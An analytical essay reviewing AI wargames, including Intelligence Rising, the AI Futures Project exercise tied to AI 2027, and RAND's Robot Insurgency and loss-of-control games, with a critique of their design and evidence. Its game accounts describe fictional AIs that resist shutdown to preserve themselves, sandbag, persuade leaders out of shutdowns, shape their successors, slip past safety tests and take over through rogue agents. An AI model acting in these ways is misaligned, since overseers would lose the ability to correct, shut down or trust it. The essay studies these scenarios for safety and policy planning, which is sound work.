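Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams playing China were typically more responsible and predictable than those playing the United States, and tended to prioritize AI safety. They also found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive and tended to "end badly for the world". Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, adding, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now".

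These claims are about how players portrayed leaders, and the authors doubt that the portrayals were accurate. Many players, who came mostly from the United States and Europe, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but the authors are not sure that confident players gave accurate portrayals. None of the in-person games took place in China. Even American players found it hard to switch from a president of one party to a president of the other, as the election rule requires. A player who has just become a Republican president has to show that the government has changed, and abandoning the previous president's agreements is an easy way to do it.

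The rules also favour China in this comparison, because only the American team faces elections. The authors noticed that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, and took this as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do. It could also mean the players did not know how to play one.

China's reputation for responsibility also depends on the player. In the AI Safety Camp game, the player for China set out to deceive his opponents, and he thought Chinese officials behave roughly this way abroad. The facilitators would have formed a different view of China if a few more players had acted like him.

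The facilitators found companies less responsible about safety than either government, especially near the end. Assigned roles can have this effect by themselves, since a player who has read that technology companies race will probably race too. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people made different forecasts from the same data depending on their assigned role. They also cite work by Babcock and others, who found that role-players interpreted the same briefing in ways that suited their role.

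Some of the study's policy advice depends on these portrayals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalisation, especially when combined with international agreements, gave players the best chance of developing safe AI, and they recommend that governments examine the option early. Facilitators made nationalisation easier for China from the start, so the games offer little independent support for this advice, though it may still be sound.

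The authors, who live in Britain and the United States, also became more willing to accept China winning the AI race, particularly if a treaty protected the autonomy of Western states. They argue that losing the race while keeping one's autonomy and values is far better than a global catastrophe. This argument doesn't depend on how well the players portrayed China.

### Whether playing changes beliefs

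CSER says one purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it does. They write that players' beliefs can change a lot, and that people who arrive with firm views about the future of AI come to appreciate how uncertain it is. Playing also makes it easier to discuss ideas that might seem too speculative at work. They think players become humbler about their own plans, because other teams keep disrupting those plans, and gain some sympathy for the actors they portray.

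The paper describes these as impressions from talking to players during and immediately after the games. It does not report how many people changed their minds or whether the change lasted.

In the first turns, especially in games played before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, players tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Later in the game they turned to catastrophic risks. The paper presents this shift as a sign of the game's value in broadening players' views, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The technology tree starts with products such as automated propaganda and ends with AGI, so the dangers players face change in the same order, and simply following the game would lead them away from privacy.

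Players often objected to a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to control what happens next. The authors suggest that this objection could reflect a realistic view of how markets work or a failure to imagine extreme outcomes, and they mention the East India Company as a precedent for such a company.

A more rigorous evaluation is at least planned. CSER says the project surveys participants before and after the game, observes them while they play and asks facilitators for assessments. It says publications will follow "shortly". In a preprint of their study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer to the evaluation as forthcoming work by Lara Mani, who had helped develop the online version of the game, and her colleagues. In the journal version, they promise results from surveys and interviews "in due course". No such evaluation appears to have been published by October 2026.

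Surveys before and after a game could show that players now expect AI to advance faster. To attribute this change to the game, the researchers would also need to survey a similar group that spent the same four hours on something else, such as a lecture on AI risk. They would need to survey both groups again some months later to see whether the change lasted. Even a lasting change would not show that the players' new beliefs were more accurate, because the game's timeline is deliberately fast.

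Individual players do report being persuaded. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes its writer's experience of playing a rogue AI in an exercise other than Intelligence Rising. People whose views did not change have less reason to write about the experience.

The three facilitators' changes of mind are the best documented. By the time each had run 15 to 20 games, they had become much more worried that competition over AI could lead to war, and they now swing between pessimism and optimism about the outcome. But they had also spent those four years working on AI and watching it advance, and they had helped write the rules that give a losing team so much reason to attack.

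## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, runs an exercise in which a person plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the teams build the AI, and a dice roll at deployment determines whether it is safe.

The exercise developed alongside *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known publication, which came out in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task, which AI researchers call superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, with disastrous results for humanity. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control.

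### Where the players come in

Players join the story in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person. China is close behind and has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can run its own copy. Both sides are using AI to speed up their research.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the organisers chose April 2027 because it is the last point in the scenario that they feel they can predict with much confidence. They think major government intervention is unlikely before an AI can do a research engineer's job, and that no company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out in the near future. After that point, they expect governments to consider extreme measures.

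Starting at this point has the players make the decisions the organisers are least sure about, which is a sensible use of an exercise. But it also means that players can't prevent the theft or regulate the company while its AI is still weak, and that the two countries are already in a close race.

A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. They play the American president, the Chinese government, the heads of AI companies and sometimes Europe. One player can represent everyone who works on AI safety. The organisers have run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each round represents a few months. The AI's abilities grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* unless the players slow that growth.

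The facilitator decides the outcome of each action, but the organisers have published little about how. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertised for a developer, and one reader interested in the job said they had found "precious little mechanical information" on the website and asked where to find a description of the exercise. Players say the facilitator rules quickly on whatever actions they propose.

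### Rolling for the AI's values

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a session with about a dozen people and wrote about it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Two other players were the president and his chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated, and each round lasted 30 minutes. The AI became more capable every round, including at training its own successors.

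The player in the AI role first rolled dice to determine what his character valued. The AI was not evil, but it would preserve itself if it had to choose between that and doing what was right for humanity. Such an AI becomes dangerous when someone proposes to switch it off or replace it, which is likely in a game where each model helps to build a better one.

Dice determine whether training produces an AI that shares human values or a misaligned one, which pursues goals its developers did not want. The dice reflect the belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. Adler already shared this belief with the organisers, who thank him among the reviewers of *AI 2027*. He could learn from the session what it is like to plan as a misaligned AI, but not how likely misalignment is, because the dice determined whether it happened.

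The odds on these dice affect how often humanity loses, as the safety roll does in Intelligence Rising. Suppose the dice produce a dangerous AI in two games out of three, and the human players lose half of those games and none of the others. The AI then wins a third of all games. If the organisers changed the dice so that every AI was dangerous, the AI would win half of all games, even though the human players played no worse.

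The odds may well vary between sessions. In one session, the AI started with the values its developers intended, plus a tendency to cheat for short-term rewards. One player later thought this mix was optimistic and the game unrealistic.

### A person playing something cleverer than people

Adler pointed out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one would probably have had better plans than he did in the role. *AI 2027* similarly compares predicting what such a system will do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A weak player can be fairly sure that a grandmaster will win without knowing how. But an exercise also needs the AI's specific moves, because the other players have to respond to them.

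A human playing the AI is likely to make it look less dangerous than it would be. The facilitator can correct for this by letting the AI's actions succeed more often, but nobody knows how large the correction should be. For example, the AI player might say that the AI talks the president out of a shutdown, while the person playing the president is unmoved because the argument came from an ordinary human. The facilitator can let the attempt fail or rule that a superhuman argument would have worked. Thomas Kwa, who played in two sessions, found that an AI could in effect take over the world by persuasion early in the game, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. He was not sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise.

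A human player also brings human reasoning to the role. In one session, all of the AIs were misaligned, yet they refused to build a superintelligence because they did not expect to be able to control it. In another, the player for the American AI stopped helping with research until people the AI trusted controlled the company, though the AI was still willing to sabotage China's project. These are clever ideas, and a real AI might have them too. But it might also keep building more capable AI despite the risk, for much the same reasons that human developers do, because a rival's AI could go ahead anyway and because it is convenient to believe that one's own safety methods are good enough.

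Some of these games teach something about the people around the AI. Players describe a session in which the Western AI was on humanity's side, but the other players did not know that. Whenever they tried to get its best work, its player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The others were horrified and took this as proof that the AI was misaligned. Its player explained after the game that the aim had been a smooth transition. The others' mistake did not depend on the AI player being superhuman.

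One person also has to represent a great many AIs. A company may run millions of copies of a model, and different users give their copies different instructions, which could give the copies separate goals. The organisers group the copies into factions because computing power is very unevenly distributed. In one of Kwa's games, the copies in OpenAI's data centres had nearly identical instructions and made up about 20% of the world's AI at the start and a little over half at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, so the organisers thought it reasonable to treat the world as having between one and four major AI factions and many minor ones. This simplification is fair as long as computing power stays that concentrated, which the scenario assumes.

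METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found a more modest way to put stronger AI into an exercise (METR 2026). In March 2026, three of its researchers spent two hours playing themselves, with their current priorities, while pretending to have AI that could handle tasks of around 200 hours, which METR expected to exist 12 to 18 months later. METR wanted to learn how its staff would use the AI, what would slow them down and how much faster they would work. The players had to guess what a better tool could do for them, which is easier than guessing what a cleverer opponent would plan. But this method doesn't help explore how an AI with its own goals would act, which is the purpose of the AI Futures exercise.

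### From the exercises to AI 2027

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises, feedback from more than 100 people, extrapolated trends and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, had worked on scenario planning there. Elsewhere on the same website, the organisers mention "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people. With 8 to 14 players each, 25 exercises would have had 200 to 350 places, so 25 fits the number of people better than "more than a dozen" does.

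AI 2027 says that running the exercises forced its authors to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss superhuman AI, and gave them a much better sense of the strategic landscape. In an exercise, a player who claims that a superintelligence would win has to say how, and another player can try to stop it. The scenario is full of reasoning at this level of detail. For example, its misaligned system, Agent-4, does not try to escape from its data centre, because the company already trusts it to help design the next system, which it can shape to suit itself. A player acting as the AI could easily arrive at the same plan.

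*AI 2027* calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It says the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. This is a good defence of using scenarios and exercises to notice missed questions, but it doesn't make the resulting story more likely to be true.

The scenario and the exercise also support each other less than they may seem to. The exercises shaped the scenario, the scenario now supplies the exercise's starting position and pace, and the same people run the sessions. A session may unfold like *AI 2027* because it started from that scenario.

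The organisers summarise the outcomes but give no counts. Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a third world war.

The game's design strongly influences two of these results. Superintelligence is due within months of the start, so a session usually ends with it unless the players stop it. The game also opens just after China has stolen the American model, so players know from their first briefing that hacking works. The design has less influence on how governments behave, because nothing in the starting position requires the person playing the president to hand power to a company. It would be useful to know how often players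 did this, and whether congressional staffers playing the president did it less often.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates later. In November 2025 it added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been its most likely year at publication and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive. An exercise that starts in April 2027 and reaches superintelligence about nine months later gets there around two years or more before that, which gives governments less time to act.

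### A cautious America and a cautious China

Kwa's two sessions differed in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In the second, which the organisers called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. The AI player drew the AI's goals from a range that included good, bad and mixed ones, and the AIs won easily.

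The AI in this game sought power but accepted certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. One of the AI's goals was to follow its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. The players used OpenAI's real specification as a reference. However, people who had been talking to the AI could rewrite the specification to match the AI's values. During a power struggle inside one company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the AI's instructions.

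Kwa explains the two results by what each government can expect if talks fail. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. Without an agreement, it would probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose, so it should accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first session, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China asks for a pause, as in the second session, it has little to offer the United States, which is ahead and unconcerned.

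A simple model shows how much of this result the briefing alone could produce. Suppose the American team values winning the race at 1 and an AI takeover at 0, and believes that racing leads to a takeover with probability *r*. Racing is then worth 1 − *r* to the Americans. A pause that removes the risk but gives China a share *s* of the benefits is worth 1 − *s*, so they should agree to it if *s* is less than *r*. If the president puts the risk at 50%, they should accept any such deal that gives China less than half the benefits, but if he puts it at 5%, China's share must be less than 5%. China's level of worry doesn't affect the American calculation unless China can change the president's mind or make racing worth less to the Americans.

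The players therefore did not have to be unusually wise in the first game or foolish in the second to produce these outcomes. The two games suggest that, with this balance of power, caution matters most in the leading country. This hypothesis depends on the organisers' assumption about who has the computing power. The balance can also shift during play. At one point, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. A month of Taiwan's chip production then equalled a larger share of what remained, which made the island even more important.

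Two games are too few to test the hypothesis. If the humans' chance of winning were 50% in both versions, they would still win the first and lose the second one time in four. The AI player draws new goals for each game, and the players may change too. Kwa followed a rule against participants identifying one another and did not say which role he had played, so outsiders can't judge how experienced the Chinese team was. Kokotajlo thought the team could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier, and he would like to try the scenario again.

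The Chinese team also had very little time. If a round covers three months, a game that starts nine months before superintelligence gives the team three rounds to change American policy. A fairer comparison would start the Chinese version a year or two earlier, use the same AI goals in both versions, and have several groups each play both.

The American version raises a further difficulty because it resembles the organisers' own proposal. *AI 2040*, which they describe as a recommendation and not a prediction, has the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence by ten years. Semafor's *View* column compared parts of the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Because the organisers put a capable president who wants a pause in the game, the exercise can examine what happens next, such as whether other countries cheat or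 the AI finds a way around the pause, but not how likely such a president is.

### Rulings, hours and imitations

Some players distrust the quick rulings that keep the game moving. One of them had also played The Endgame, which *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes as a live role-play in which about 40 people act as AI companies, investors and the Chinese government over three rounds. In a comment on that piece, the player wished that both games responded accurately to creative strategies, instead of depending on what the game master had time to work out on the spot. This is a serious limitation for an exercise about AI strategy, because the organisers most want to learn from unusual plans, which a facilitator is least prepared to judge.

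The same player recalled that the AI Futures session took more than six hours, rather than the four the organisers had stated, and that players learned about as much from The Endgame in an hour and a half. This is one person's impression, but if others share it, the extra hours are justified only by what the organisers learn, since players could learn as much in less time.

The organisers do not seem to have answered these complaints directly, but their plan for an online version would deal with part of the problem. Language models would play the other characters, so no facilitator would be needed, and the organisers hoped that millions of people would eventually take part. A model would still have to decide whether an unusual plan works. Contrary Sim, a game inspired by *AI 2027* and presented in *Contrary Research Retreat*, already has an AI game master that rules on all five teams' actions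 at once. According to its description, the game has "no dice" and no luck, but the rulings are still improvised. An AI game master does make it easy to submit the same moves a hundred times and see how much the outcome varies, which would be impractical with a human facilitator.

The most informative adaptation concerns animals. Sentient Futures, which campaigns for the welfare of all sentient beings, reports in *AGI × Animals Wargame* that it ran the AI Futures exercise once unchanged to learn its mechanics, then wrote a new scenario. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played the new scenario in Warsaw, two to a role, in four rounds over three hours. Each player received a set of "probability cards", so they probably had some say in the odds of an action.

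The new game's scenario began in January 2029. China was rolling out an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, and the players included meat companies, animal campaigners and their funders. The contest between the United States and China still dominated the game. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, a brief agreement to pause AI collapsed, and China stockpiled food for war. An earlier run of the animal scenario had also ended with the two countries escalating and animal welfare pushed aside.

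Sentient Futures lists this convergence towards great-power conflict among its main observations. The result is more interesting than it would have been in another run of the original exercise, because the topic, the starting year and most of the roles were different. But the organisers had kept the race between the two countries, and after the second round they announced that American companies had built AGI, which would naturally turn players towards the race. The organisers said that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals. If the two countries still drifted towards war under that rule, the race would be a less likely explanation.

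## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, all the players advise the American president during a cyberattack that turns out to be the work of AI agents outside anyone's control. Nobody plays the AI or China. The organisers wrote the whole crisis beforehand, so the facilitator has little to improvise. Four groups played it over two months starting in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October.

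### The "Day After" format

RAND developed the format in the early 1990s to think about nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, put teams through crises in which someone had used a nuclear weapon against the United States, one of its allies or a third country. In the original format, players first face a crisis as it builds, then see the day after the worst has happened, and finally return to the present to ask what could have prevented the crisis or improved the response. According to *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a post on a wargaming blog, this last step sets the format apart from other crisis exercises.

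According to the same post, RAND first used the format as a kind of opinion survey. It ran successive groups of Washington policymakers through the same crisis to find the main schools of thought about what to do. Such a survey needs many respondents but no opponent, so nobody in the room can surprise the players or react to their decisions.

In the AI version, 10 to 16 players form the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where department and agency heads agree on advice for the president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. In each of the two turns, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, then recommend what to do. After the second turn, the facilitator asks them to reconsider what they did in the first. Backcasting, formerly the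 format's final step, is now optional, though at least two of the four Robot Insurgency groups did it.

The series is normally set 12 to 18 months ahead, but Robot Insurgency starts in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year away for its players. The facilitator tells them to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are much as they are today. This avoids a long briefing, but it makes the scenario odd, because AI agents have become able to take over factories while the defences against them have not improved.

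Smith and colleagues started with a crisis because they doubt that the American government will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to incidents, so they look for things worth preparing beforehand. The exercise assumes this view and cannot test it.

Robot Insurgency is a small part of a large programme. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in the programme's first year, across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play summed over all players. At two hours a session, that is 13 or 14 players per session. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds. Shamir and colleagues used the same format for their European sessions.

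### The two turns

The first turn begins after a large cyberattack on the United States. The attack targets software-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power controls. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, and disruptions extend across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world.

The government cannot tell who is responsible, but the players still have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against states that may be involved.

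The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking control of factories. They are damaging economies and armed forces, nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate. The facilitator asks the players to look back at their earlier advice and say what they would do now.

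A RAND working paper quoted by The Sociable, a technology news site, also uses the phrase "robot insurgency" to describe people with advanced AI doing harm through hacked robots. In the exercise, such people are among the suspects in turn 1, and turn 2 replaces them with agents with no one in charge.

### Why players needed to know who did it

If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players thought they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents could spread further.

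The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive, because the United States would find it very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Players in all four groups therefore suggested that the government invest in analysing AI-enabled cyberattacks and attributing them quickly.

Two of the three explanations lead to cooperation with China, so the players could have chosen a response without fully identifying the attacker. They mainly needed to know whether China was behind the attack, which may be quicker to determine than which of many suspects was responsible.

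The attack could fit two categories at once if a Chinese company built the agents and lost control of them, because it would then come both from China and from a rogue AI. Players wanted a way to trace agents to their origin or owner and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and in this case they would need both. Turn 2 reveals that the agents are acting on their own, but that alone does not show who built them.

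Invented values can illustrate when attribution is worth waiting for. Let *p* be the probability that China carried out the attack. The players can mobilise against China, seek its cooperation, or hold off on both. The right commitment is worth 1, the wrong one −2, and holding off 0. Mobilising is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, and cooperating is worth (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 1 − 3*p*. The players should therefore mobilise if *p* is above two thirds, cooperate if it is below one third, and hold off in between.

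If they could learn the truth before choosing, they would always get 1. At *p* = 0.5 their best choice without that knowledge is worth 0, so attribution adds 1. At *p* = 0.9 mobilising is already worth 0.7, so attribution adds only 0.3. Knowing the culprit is most valuable to a group that is evenly split between the two explanations. In an exercise, the person who writes the briefing largely determines how evenly the group is split.

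Waiting is also harmful if more attacks are coming. If waiting is worth −1 instead of 0, it is never the best choice. Even at *p* = 0.5, either commitment is worth −0.5 on average, so players should choose one of them despite the uncertainty. The players in the exercise reasoned similarly. All four groups worried about further attacks and said that uncertainty about them would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive.

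After a week in the scenario, participants learn the culprit's identity for certain. Real investigators would more likely offer a degree of confidence, and a president would have to decide whether it was high enough to act on. A government could discuss that threshold before a crisis and also try to make attribution faster.

The assumption that the responses rule each other out also needs testing. The United States and the Soviet Union kept negotiating in October 1962 while their forces were on high alert, so a government can prepare for war with a rival while talking to it. Locking down networks together requires much more trust than negotiating does, and the players may well be right that a military build-up would destroy that trust. But that depends on how China would react, and no one in this exercise plays China.

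### What players would do whoever was responsible

The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps they would take regardless of the attacker. They settled on three kinds:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attack may have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

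This is probably the most useful result for someone writing a response plan, because the plan can begin with these steps while investigators are still working. But "no-regret" is too generous for some of them, since isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it. The players worried that their emergency measures would have large social and economic effects they could not estimate. In every group, some players also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences, which also run in data centres. A plan would need to specify which data centres stay connected and who decides.

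### What players found they lacked

Some of the needs that Smith and colleagues list came up in all four runs and others in only one or two.

| What players wanted | Runs in which it came up |
|---|---|
| Faster attribution of AI-enabled attacks | Four |
| A way to shut down compromised or exposed machines | Four |
| A way to strike back at the rogue agents | Four |
| Backups for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care | Four |
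| A channel to China for this kind of threat, set up beforehand | Four |
| Plans for developing AI defences during an attack | Four, from at least some players |
| Plans for communicating with the public | Two |
| Communications that the agents could not have compromised | One |

The last row shows why the number of runs is a poor guide to importance. In turn 2, all four groups recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, other governments and civil society. Only one group is reported to have pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed for that coordination. If that group was right, the rest of the response depends on solving this problem first.

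The players' most detailed practical demand was for a shutdown. They wanted to disable only the most dangerous robots and control systems, and doubted that the government could switch off every one in the country. To disable the dangerous ones, officials would need to know which machines are in use and where, and to quickly reach the companies that make and run them. Many robots are imported, so some of those companies would be abroad.

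Some players suggested building the off switches into the hardware, because a compromised machine may not carry out a software command. In two backcasting discussions, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government disable millions of networked products would also be an attractive target for attackers.

Players were just as unsure about which infrastructure to disconnect first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was too broad to help them decide what to unplug. Smith and colleagues say they invited current officials from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community, but they do not list Homeland Security. Another part of the government may therefore already have some of the information the players lacked.

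Players wanted the government to be able to capture copies of the agents' model and study them quickly. Most people with the right skills work for AI companies, so the players were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange for the companies to help. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing.

Other gaps appeared only when players learned that the agents were acting alone. Players wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology in order to communicate with them, and they wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Stronger weapons would destroy more of the country's own equipment.

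The two groups that discussed the public disagreed about what people should be asked to do. Some players favoured a form of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that this could escalate the crisis and that people would also wreck equipment needed to end it. They agreed only that the government would need to communicate well.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in turn 2, so they put a lot of weight on preparation. They did so partly because the organisers let the agents spread so far before asking for new advice. If the scenario had paused after a day, with agents in a few dozen data centres, the same players might have emphasised containment more and backups less.

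### Fifty players, 17 of them officials

The four groups had very different members, according to the figures Smith and colleagues give.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
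| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government. Eleven of those were in run 4, and the other six were among the 39 players in the first three runs. Run 3 had no principals, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts. The accompanying text, however, describes two groups as including principals in roles they knew firsthand and the other two as mixes of former principals and analysts, which would put principals in all four groups.

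Run 4 is the only session that resembled a real meeting of the Principals Committee. Comparing it with run 3 would have shown whether officials and junior analysts gave different advice, and so which results depend on experience. But Smith and colleagues combine the four runs, and they report mainly what players discussed and wanted, with much less on what each group finally told the president.

The mixture of participants does strengthen some results, since every item that came up in all four runs came up among both experienced officials and young analysts. This agreement is weaker support for claims about what the government cannot do. A former deputy secretary's statement that the United States has no plan for shutting down robots is some evidence that it has none, but a junior analyst who says the same may simply not know of one.

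Nearly all the players had a connection to the subject. RAND chose analysts who were familiar with AI and AI policy, and sought officials whose offices dealt with AI or had national security duties that AGI might affect. It then added people recommended by invitees or by its own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest. A real cabinet would probably include members who found the idea of a rogue AI absurd, and it might spend much of its first meeting arguing about that.

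### How much came from the script

The main finding is about attribution, but much of the need to identify the attacker came from how the organisers designed turn 1. They withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players how to respond without knowing which of several candidates was responsible, so any group would have discussed who did it.

The script explains less well why it mattered so much who was responsible. The players could have decided that the same response suited every culprit, and they did find some measures that did. Their view that a Chinese attack and a rogue AI call for opposite policies towards Beijing is therefore the more informative result. It raises the question of how much cooperation with China would survive a partial mobilisation, which can be studied outside an exercise.

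The interest in shutdowns has a similar origin, since the turn 1 scenario already included shutting down digital systems. The blog that published *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* also summarises a 1973 RAND paper by Peter deLeon, who warned designers about giving players a menu of options. A menu can unintentionally make some choices look better than others, and players may not try to invent new ones. In Robot Insurgency, the menu is the set of courses of action from the players' fictional staffs.

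RAND also made small changes to the scenario and to these courses of action between runs, to "help sharpen the discussion". This is sensible if the aim is to improve each session, but it makes agreement among the four groups weaker evidence than if they had all played the same version. The organisers had watched earlier groups and may have sharpened the points those groups found interesting, which would have made later groups more likely to raise them.

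The findings also depend on interpretation. Notetakers recorded both what players asked for and what the discussion implied would be useful. RAND analysts who had observed the sessions then decided which judgements had mattered most. For example, when players said that they needed to understand the rogue AI, the analysts inferred that the government needed to be able to assess AI models rapidly. The inference is reasonable, but a different analyst could have inferred a need for better records from AI companies.

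*Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an older exercise in the same format, which RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. Its players faced cyberattacks on the United States during a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia. They too concluded that the country might not know who was attacking, or even whether an attack was under way. This is only a partial check on the later result, because the 1995 scenario also had an ambiguous cause, with failures that seemed to come from both foreign attackers and domestic groups. Both exercises hid the culprit, so both would produce a demand for attribution.

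In 1995 the players broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that it was even possible. The 2025 players shared the doubt but wanted the ability to do it anyway. One likely reason is that the machines in the later scenario were killing people, so switching them off would stop the harm directly.

Uncertainty also seems to have had opposite effects in the two exercises, so planners should not assume that leaders who lack information will always wait. Molander and colleagues warned in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, their summary of the 1995 work, that failing to tell attacks from accidents could lead to very cautious military responses. The Robot Insurgency players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them more aggressive. The contrast may be enough to explain by their situations, since the 1995 participants were weighing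 a war in the Persian Gulf while the Robot Insurgency players were trying to stop deaths at home.

The 1995 players' first recommendation was to put someone in the Executive Office of the President in charge. Robot Insurgency lists no similar need, probably because its exercise began with the right people already in a meeting, chaired by a national security adviser and supplied with staff work. A real government might spend the first hours of such a crisis working out who should attend.

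RAND plans to vary the conditions in future runs. It may let some players attribute the attack quickly, give others a scenario with better-protected infrastructure, and give others a finished playbook to criticise. The first variation would show whether players act differently once they have the attribution capability they asked for. Varying the culprit as well would be even more informative. If China is guilty in half the sessions and a rogue AI in the other half, and players receive good but inconclusive evidence, the organisers could count how often players mobilise against China when the AI is responsible and they will soon need China's help.

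## RAND's later exercises on loss of control, biology, unrest and rivalry between states

RAND has used the same two-hour format for many other crises, including a pandemic, a campaign to inflame protests and a sudden loss of jobs. Comparing the exercises gives a rough idea of which needs arise in AI crises generally and which are specific to one scenario.

Girven's count of 52 sessions dates from autumn 2025, and RAND now refers to hundreds. Eight of its reports cover 102 games in total: four of Robot Insurgency, six each of Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, ten of Viral Uplift, seven of Societal Warfare, 26 on loss of control, 26 on economic disruption, and the 17 in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*. The number of distinct games is almost certainly lower, because some scenarios appear in more than one report. If "hundreds" means at least 200, these reports describe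 at most about half of the games.

### Five scenarios on loss of control

RAND ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026 and later reported on them together. The games treat loss of control broadly, as a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". The five scenarios are Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. They do not include Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents are plainly out of control.

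In every game, advances in AGI have outpaced governance, and players have to come up with immediate and longer-term responses. Because the scenarios start from that premise, they are weak evidence that governments are unprepared. The players' ideas about what to prepare are more useful.

In Cyber Surprise, American officials do not know whether anyone has lost control of an AI. Faster, Please's *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account in a pro-growth newsletter, describes six sessions held in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and a few former senior security officials again played the president's advisers. In the scenario, they learn that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs faults in software. American spies, who have long relied on such faults to get into Chinese networks, are losing their access.

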